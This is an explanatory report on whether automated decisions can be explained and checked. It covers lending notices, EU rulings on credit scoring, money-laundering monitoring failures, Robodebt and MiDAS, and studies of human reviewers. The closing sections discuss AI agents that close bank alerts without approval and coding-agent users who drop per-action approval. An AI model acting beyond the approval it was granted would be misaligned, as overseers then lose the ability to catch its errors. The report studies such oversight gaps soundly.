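The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it argued that much of its guidance had imposed burdens without proper rulemaking, and announced that it was limiting enforcement to areas where a statute required it. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", and the CFPB might reissue some of the documents.

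Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them. The commentary also still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Refused applicants can sue, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law center, has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But a lender that explains its model badly now has less reason to fear the CFPB.

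### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a broader revision of Regulation B, which took effect on July 21. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists three main changes, which concern disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of the three concerns adverse action notices.

Disparate impact occurs when a policy that doesn't mention a protected characteristic still falls more heavily on one group. For example, a model might take points off applicants from certain colleges and so reject more Black applicants than white ones. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not authorize liability for disparate impact, though intentional discrimination remains illegal. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) condemned the change, and the law firm Greenberg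 Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautioned that courts might disagree with the CFPB's reading.

A notice explains the decision for only one applicant. They may learn that their college lowered their score, but they can't tell whether the same factor mostly affects people of one race. Finding that out requires data on many applicants and someone with a legal reason to demand it. The 2026 rule leaves individual explanations intact but weakens the federal basis for investigating such patterns.

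### Wrong reasons at Earnest

State governments can still act. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them and did not admit breaking the law.

When Earnest's employees refused an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked factors that Earnest's models used, including school rank and type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

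Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and the company then asked an employee to work out why the lending model had refused the application. The employee could not see how the lending model had reached its decision, and so could only guess. The 2022 circular had warned lenders about this situation.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also objected to a factor in Earnest's model for refinancing student loans. Until September 2017, the model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the office said was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. A lender facing the same allegation today could cite the CFPB's 2026 rule in its defense, at least against the part of the claim based on ECOA. The rule is no defense for notices that contain false reasons.

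Earnest agreed to stop using college default rates and school rank. It must have methods to ensure that its lending models are interpretable and to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice, which is more than Regulation B explicitly requires. It must also keep records of automated decisions for four years and report to the attorney general on its compliance.

The case shows that wrong reasons can persist for years, because an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has no cause to complain. It does not show how common wrong reasons are.

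### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide who owes this information when one company calculates a score and another uses it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

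If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. This is a version of the problem of many hands in which responsibility is split between companies.

The court closed the gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would almost always refuse a consumer whose score was too low.

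Such scoring is therefore illegal unless the person explicitly consents, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or it is necessary for a contract. Where it relies on consent or a contract, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The ruling leaves room for argument over what "strongly" means. It may not cover a lender that weighs a score against other evidence, and an applicant can't easily tell how much weight the lender gave the score.

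### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain

A second case concerned how much an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that included a score suggesting her credit standing was very good.

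An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The company provided nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done its duty. The woman went back to court. An expert appointed by the new court thought she needed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had scored her by the same rule as other people.

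In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Organizations have to provide this explanation even if their model is complicated.

The court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. In the car loan example, the lender could write, "If you had owed less than 10% of your credit card limits, you would have passed." This is more useful than the American notice, which would not have mentioned the cards.

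A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This lets someone outside the company check the explanation against the real calculation. The process can be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court had found in the woman's favor, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

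American lenders must give or offer reasons after every refusal. The right the CJEU described covers only automated decisions, and a person has to request the explanation. But they can then demand more detail and have a court check the explanation.

### New EU duties on lenders

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain clearly, on request, any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of a consumer's data. Consumers can also request a review by a person. The directive covers assessments that are only partly automated, so it avoids some of the argument over Article 22. Member states were due to apply it from November 20, 2026.

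The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its developers will have to document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. Lenders that use it will have to monitor it. These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for credit assessment were postponed to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

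Some existing systems may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act still gives systems already on the market a grace period, which generally lasts until someone significantly changes their design. This could give lenders a reason to keep old models running.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences, and customer service staff could not explain them. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, made the lending decisions.

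New York's Department of Financial Services investigated whether Goldman Sachs had discriminated against women. It interviewed people who had complained, reviewed thousands of pages of records and analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (March 2021) found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. For the individual complaints the department examined, the bank could cite lawful factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Some couples had wrongly assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same credit record.

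The department did criticize poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The bank could explain its decisions to a regulator but had given its customers no useful answer. Part of the reason is that Regulation B covers refusals to lend the amount someone requested, so a person who never asked for a particular limit generally has no right to reasons for getting a low one.

The investigation covered one card in one state and relied on the bank's own data. It tested whether the bank had treated women and men with similar finances alike, but not whether its model was accurate or produced good reasons for its decisions.

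### Lending decisions by people and software

*Rise of the Machines* found higher profits and fewer defaults when software made car-loan decisions. One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013, then randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the software or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans. Because the assignment was random, differences in the applicants are unlikely to explain the results, so the experiment is unusually strong evidence about the decisions themselves.

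For simple, low-risk loans, people and software did about equally well. The software's advantage came mostly from riskier and more complex applications, where human judgment might seem most useful.

Borrowers did not necessarily benefit, because the software set interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher on average. The higher rates account for some of the extra profit.

The data also showed that the human underwriters favored loans just below a cutoff, which no individual file would have shown. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for the dealers' business, and they approved unusually many loans just below this cutoff, at lower rates and to riskier borrowers. After three years, the software's loans just below the cutoff had a default rate 8 percentage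 points lower than the underwriters' loans there.

Khoei's study of the pandemic was less favorable to software, but the two findings are compatible. The lender in this experiment served much riskier borrowers, nearly a quarter of whom defaulted, and the experiment did not test how the software would perform in a sudden crisis. Human discretion may also improve on a score. In the *Machine + Man* experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) let half of a group of lenders adjust a machine-generated score, and the *Rise of the Machines* slides summarize the result as a small improvement.

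None of these results shows whether refused applicants received accurate reasons. Loan performance also can't show whether the refusals were right, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

### Easier to audit but harder to contest

Supporters of automated lending argue that it makes decisions easier to check. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made a general version of this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A lender that has kept its model and data can rerun an old application with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes. An investigator can't rerun a loan officer's judgment this way, and the officer may not know what influenced it.

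Until 2018, underwriters at the lender Earnest could overrule its model without recording why. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office found internal messages in which staff discussed one another's biases, and cases where applicants with similar finances got different results. The underwriters' decisions are now much harder to reconstruct than the scorecard's treatment of college default rates, which followed a fixed rule.

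However, this advantage depends on the lender keeping the right records and on somebody having access to them. New York's regulator could examine 400,000 Apple Card applications, but a refused applicant usually sees only a few words about their own. They can correct an error in their credit report, but if the report is right and the lender's stated reason is wrong, as Massachusetts alleged at Earnest, they cannot tell from the notice.

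Even an accurate reason may not help the applicant much. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that changing one factor in real life often changes others. An applicant who takes a better-paid job, for example, may lose points for having just changed jobs. The lender may also replace its model before the applicant reapplies.

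Lenders have some good reasons to withhold details. Competitors could copy a model, and applicants could learn to look safer without being safer, for example by moving card debt somewhere the model doesn't count it. These are reasonable arguments against publishing the whole scorecard, but not against telling an applicant that lower card balances would have changed the decision.

On balance, automation has made lending easier for regulators to audit, if the lender keeps good records. The evidence that it has made decisions easier for applicants to contest is much weaker. In the US, applicants can still compel a lender to give reasons, but few can find out whether those reasons are true without suing or persuading a regulator to investigate.

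## Automated compliance checks and failures that went unnoticed

A broken check for money laundering can go unnoticed for years, because a launderer whom the bank's software misses has no reason to complain. A refused borrower, by contrast, at least knows about the refusal. The bank's customers who do complain are mostly honest people whose payments it has held up, so their pressure pushes the bank toward fewer alerts.

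### From a payment to a report

Banks in most countries must look for signs of money laundering and report them. They do this mainly through transaction monitoring, which usually has five steps.

1. Data feed: the bank copies its transactions into the monitoring software, with codes for the type of payment and account.
2. Rule or model: the software compares the transactions with fixed rules, such as a limit on cash deposits within five days, or scores them with a statistical model.
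3. Alert: if a transaction matches a rule or scores highly, the software opens an alert.
4. Analyst: an employee studies the customer's history, then closes the alert or passes it to a senior colleague.
5. Report: if the activity still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to a government agency. In the US this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

Sanctions screening checks the names of customers, and of people sending or receiving payments, against official lists of people banks must not serve. The software has to accept near matches because a name can have several spellings, so it also flags innocent people with similar names. Banks must also report every cash transaction above a fixed amount, about $10,000 in the US, whether or not it looks suspicious.

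If analysts fall behind, unread alerts pile up and managers can count them. But a fault in the data feed or the rules reduces the number of alerts, so the analysts may even seem to be catching up.

### What an audit of closed alerts can find

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 100 are illicit. Its software detects 90% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

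| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. An analyst who handles 20 a day will see a real one about once a week and spend the rest of the time closing false alarms.

To save time, the bank introduces software that closes alerts automatically. It correctly closes 9,000 false alarms and wrongly closes 9 of the 90 real alerts. The bank could truthfully report that 99.9% of these closures were correct, although it missed a tenth of the real cases.

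An auditor then checks a random 5% of the closed alerts, or about 450 files. On average, the sample contains 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 of the wrongly closed alerts. The chance that it contains none is about

0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

To have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly closed alert, the auditor would need to check about 28% of the closed alerts, or 2,550 files. Repeating the 5% audit every month would almost certainly find a mistake within a year, but by the end of that year the software would have wrongly closed 108 real alerts. These estimates assume that the auditor recognizes a mistake on seeing it.

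Planting test cases is much more efficient. If the software wrongly closes 10% of the alerts that ought to stay open, and the bank feeds in 100 invented alerts of this kind, the chance that the software closes none of them is about 1 in 38,000. But the invented cases have to resemble real crimes, and criminals change their methods.

The ten illicit transactions that never raised an alert are harder to find. A 5% sample of all the transactions that raised no alert would contain about 49,500 transactions and, on average, only 0.5 illicit ones. Banks can instead examine transactions just below a rule's threshold to see whether any should have been reported, though this will not reveal payments that never reached the software.

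### Commonwealth Bank and the missing code

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced cash machines that counted deposits and credited them immediately. Anyone could deposit cash anonymously, at any hour and without limit. These facts come from a statement that the bank agreed with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, and published with the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

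The bank had ten business days to report each cash deposit of A$10,000 or more. Its software found deposits at the new machines by searching for two transaction codes, and the bank tested this process when it launched the machines. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code to get rid of an error message in its online banking service, but nobody added the new code to the search.

For almost three years, the software did not report deposits with that code. The bank eventually filed 53,506 late reports, covering A$624.7 million. Of these, 1,656 concerned money-laundering syndicates under police investigation, or accounts linked to them.

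The late reports covered about 95% of the large cash deposits at the machines but equaled only 2.3% of all the large-cash reports the bank filed in those years. A manager who watched the bank's total would hardly have noticed the gap. A separate count for the machines would have shown reports almost disappearing while deposits grew quickly.

AUSTRAC discovered the problem in August 2015. The bank had mentioned two large deposits at the machines in a report about suspicious activity, and AUSTRAC could not find the matching cash reports. After AUSTRAC asked about them, the bank traced the cause and filed the rest of the missing reports within about six weeks.

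The bank had repeated warnings about the machines, though nobody seems to have warned it about the missing code. It reported suspected laundering through the machines in 2014, and by July 2015 it had evidence that criminal syndicates were using them to launder millions of dollars. That December, AUSTRAC warned banks about anonymous deposits without a daily limit. The bank did not begin to impose limits until November 2017. A limit is a hard block, and the bank admitted that imposing one earlier would have disrupted the syndicates.

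A second fault affected 778,370 accounts. When the bank merged data from two systems in October 2012, the field showing whether an account was personal or commercial was left empty. Many monitoring rules depended on that field, so they didn't work properly. The bank found this error itself in June 2014 but took until October 2015 to restore full monitoring.

People made errors that were just as hard to see. For example, the bank had misunderstood the law, so its analysts did not report suspicious activity if they had reported something similar about the same customer in the previous three months. The bank agreed to a penalty of A$700 million. Both sides accepted that it had not broken the law deliberately.

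### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, the main gap in monitoring came from a decision that managers left in place. From about 2011, the bank did not monitor domestic ACH payments, which are electronic transfers used for wages and bills. It also left out most checks and transfers between its own accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the bank failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion between January 2018 and April 2024, or 92% of the total. Many carried little risk, but the bank had not systematically reviewed its decision to exclude them since 2008.

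In 2012, the bank's staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments, but an executive rejected the idea. Employees pointed out the gap again in 2019 and 2020. The OCC, the bank's internal auditors and three outside consultants criticized other parts of the monitoring program.

The bank's annual reviews of its coverage made the gap harder to see. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a 2017 review that recorded no active monitoring of domestic ACH payments. Later reviews listed ACH payments as covered because the software monitored the small share that went abroad, and nobody traced actual payments through the system to check.

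A monitoring rule can also be in place but unlikely ever to raise an alert. TD Bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two rules designed for wire transfers. These raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle transfers at $10,000 in any 30 days, so the activity that would trigger an alert could hardly occur in practice. In 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules. The OCC could compel an answer, but such an answer is useful only if the regulator also asks how many alerts a rule has raised.

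In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and reports to its board marked the investigation teams' status in red. There was no similar warning for payments that had never produced an alert.

Much of the delay was due to cost. Executives expected the anti-money-laundering budget to stay flat while the bank grew. From 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no monitoring rules and removed at least nine. For rules about high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of alerts.

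In the summer of 2023, tests of replacement software showed how much the old system was missing. An outside consultant warned that alerts would rise sharply, and the bank later estimated it would need almost three times as many staff to handle them. According to FinCEN, the global head of anti-money laundering knew about the difference but did not tell the board or regulators. Executives then saw at least four presentations about it. The bank began to fix the problem only after one of its regulators found out.

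Branch employees did not make up for the software's failures. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The leader of one sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Five other employees helped a second network.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty, admitting the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitting nor denying the rest of FinCEN's findings. Its penalties totaled about $3.1 billion. They included a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452.4 million, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). FinCEN also ordered a review of what individual employees had done or failed to do, the first of its kind according to JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN*.

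### Starling and the 39 names

Starling, a British app-based bank, used software to check its customers against the UK sanctions list. Because of a wrong setting, the software checked only for the 39 people on the list, out of 3,088, who were UK citizens or lived in the UK. The fault lasted from July 2017 until early 2023.

From July 2022 the software raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers. Nobody noticed for seven months, because the bank did not track the number of alerts. Its compliance department found the fault in January 2023, when it began its first full review of sanctions screening. The bank then screened its 3.5 million customers again and received about 48,000 alerts, a rate of 1.4%. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

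The FCA had come close to identifying the problem almost two years earlier. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy. It also criticized Starling for not properly explaining why it accepted the risk of missing others. The bank began a program to improve its financial-crime controls but did not change the setting.

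If a Starling employee had tested the screening software with one random name from the sanctions list, there was a 98.7% chance that the software would have missed it and the test would have exposed the failure. Starling had no formal method for testing its screening and no record that anyone had tested it.

The FCA fined Starling £29 million, partly for a separate failure. In September 2021 the bank had agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. The engineers who had to change the software did not know about the restriction.

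### Robodebt

Two government systems made the opposite mistake. They accused innocent people, who noticed at once and often complained.

Australia introduced the scheme later known as Robodebt in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly hidden their earnings. Investigators had previously looked into such cases, for example by asking employers for pay records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the automated method:

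1. Take the person's annual income from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with the income that the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that they did not underreport.
5. If they can't, demand repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it calculates a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

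Averaging worked only for people with steady earnings. The expert who examined it for the later Royal Commission wrote in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to get a false result because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. In all, it wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, as The New Daily (2023) reported.

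Complaints quickly reached the press, a tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates government agencies. The tribunal rejected debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114, according to The Canberra Times. The department did not appeal important rulings against it in 2017, but it kept using the method for everyone else. Each ruling settled only one person's case, while an appeal would have risked a court judgment against the whole scheme. Other recipients could not easily learn about the rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions of this kind.

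The Ombudsman could look at the scheme as a whole. The government paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and in April the Ombudsman concluded that it was lawful and the scheme resumed. But the Department of Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation.

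The government stopped relying only on averages in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and canceled debts but including A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and BTW Media reports that the Federal Court has approved a second settlement.

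The Royal Commission found that officials had failed to tell the Cabinet about the averaging or the legal advice, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme*. The commission also considered removing people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

The Robodebt royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: an official who had misled the Ombudsman and another who had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation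 could not be used in a criminal trial.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of fraud, decide the case and start collecting money with no employee involved. It compared what people had reported with their employers' records, and sometimes spread three months' earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings.

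When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could decide they had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings had put the error rate at 93%. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud had still received too much money by mistake.

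Employees had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of the findings in those cases were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure exactly how much the employees helped.

Many people discovered the accusation only when the state took their money, after the normal appeal period had passed. Those who did appeal could clear their own names, but the system kept making the same error in other cases. The agency also had a financial reason to be slow, because penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

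The fully automatic decisions ended in 2015, after a federal lawsuit and growing criticism. Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

At both agencies, people who complained could get an answer about their own case but could not make the agency stop using the method. The Royal Commission proposed a body with the power to audit automated decision systems and wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Such a body could have compared the averages with actual pay records before the government sent thousands of letters.

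### AI agents that investigate alerts

Some banks now use AI agents to do part of a compliance analyst's job. An agent can collect a customer's records, search the news, compare the activity with earlier alerts and write a summary. It then either recommends that an employee close or escalate the alert, or closes it without an employee's approval. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells compliance software, announced agents for sanctions alerts and customer reviews in July 2025.

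The best argument for these agents is that they could make broader monitoring affordable. TD Bank avoided adding monitoring rules partly because people would have had to review the extra alerts. If an agent could reliably close most false alarms, a bank could monitor more payments and still leave its analysts time for difficult cases.

But the agent receives only what the earlier steps send it, so it would not have found TD Bank's unmonitored checks or the 3,049 names missing from Starling's search. It also adds another step at which a real case can be missed, and a small audit of closed alerts is unlikely to reveal this soon.

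Regulators have given banks little specific advice about agents that close alerts. In October 2025 FinCEN and the US banking regulators confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to report suspicious activity. This saves analysts from writing up thousands of harmless cases. But if a bank applies the same policy to an agent, auditors may be unable to find out why the agent closed an alert. Keeping a record is almost no extra work for an agent, so the reason for the exemption is weaker.

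In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that cover financial firms' use of AI agents. In the EU, anti-money-laundering rules that apply from July 2027 require meaningful human intervention when software decides whether to accept or keep a customer. The rules do not clearly require it when software closes an alert.

When the US agencies issued SR 26-2 in April 2026, they also withdrew SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on how model risk guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies did not replace it. The statement covered which systems counted as models, how to avoid duplicate testing, and how to update a system quickly when criminals change their methods.

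The withdrawal of SR 21-8 may matter less than it seems, because that guidance was partly meant to reassure banks that they did not have to test too much. The narrower scope of SR 26-2 has a larger effect, because it still covers statistical models that score payments but leaves out simple fixed rules and AI agents. It would therefore not cover a bank's system in which fixed rules raise alerts and an AI agent closes them.

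The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, still applies to the whole process and requires independent testing of a bank's program. Prosecutors relied on this law, not on model risk guidance, in the TD Bank case. TD Bank had independent testing, but according to FinCEN, the tests missed important gaps.

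## Whether a human reviewer restores accountability

After a scandal over an automated system, the usual remedy is to put a person back in the decision chain. European law already gives some people the right to have a human intervene in an automated decision. An employee who must approve each output before it takes effect could in principle do most of the loan officer's old jobs.

### What a reviewer needs

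A reviewer needs enough time to examine each case and information from outside the system they are checking, because someone who sees only a recommendation has nothing to compare it with. They also need the competence to recognize a mistake, the authority to reject a recommendation, and assurance that they won't be penalized for doing so. If a manager counts how many cases a reviewer clears in an hour, or demands a written reason for every disagreement with the software but none for agreeing, approving is safer for the reviewer than refusing.

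Reviewers often lack at least one of these. Employees at Earnest who had to explain refusals could not see how the lending model worked, and JPMorgan's model reviewers could not make an impatient trading office wait. Even a reviewer with all five has to stay alert for rare mistakes by a machine that is usually right, which people find difficult.

### Experiments with students and pilots

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

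Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments in front of them showed something else. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A warning that the software makes mistakes may therefore do little to help a reviewer catch them.

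The aid still raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 to 89, but the students were a poor backup when it failed.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether making people answer for their work keeps them more alert. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the automated system failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice less often. This suggests that a company should judge reviewers by the mistakes they catch or miss, not by their speed.

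The result was less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots in simulated flights that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer to their airlines and regulators, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

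Skitka's team found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Reviewers can also reject good advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Most of the researchers worked for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

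The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do sums, as a stand-in for a job, and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" model excluded both factors. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well.

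The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favored women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favored men with the generic one. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the generic model's bias from affecting the results.

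But the participants often went against the AI's ratings. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model every time, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The participants' choices still reflected some of the model's bias, even though they ignored much of its useful information.

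Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own views of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest that a reviewer's authority to refuse may have little effect if the employer prefers the biased result.

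### When lenders know more than the model

The *Machine + Man* experiment is more favorable to human judgment. Costello and colleagues studied 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used a credit-scoring service that recommended a credit limit for each customer. A randomly chosen half also received an on-screen slider to adjust the recommendation based on their own knowledge.

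The lenders with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers. However, the adjustments measurably improved credit risk only among private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider ended up with riskier loans but gained more orders. The data covered only five months, and Anna Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

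*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in small-business lending. Loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI recommendations achieved when decisions drew on "soft" information, such as impressions of an owner that don't fit into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

The instructions reviewers receive may matter too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

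Lenders like these have an advantage over many reviewers of automated decisions because they know the customers and bear some of the consequences. An employee who sees only the data the model used can't contribute in the same way.

### Approval habits with coding agents

Programmers' use of AI agents has become a large test of human approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands for the user. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action.

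Users tend to give up this control as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, because they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

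Anthropic plausibly takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Others interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users failed to stop.

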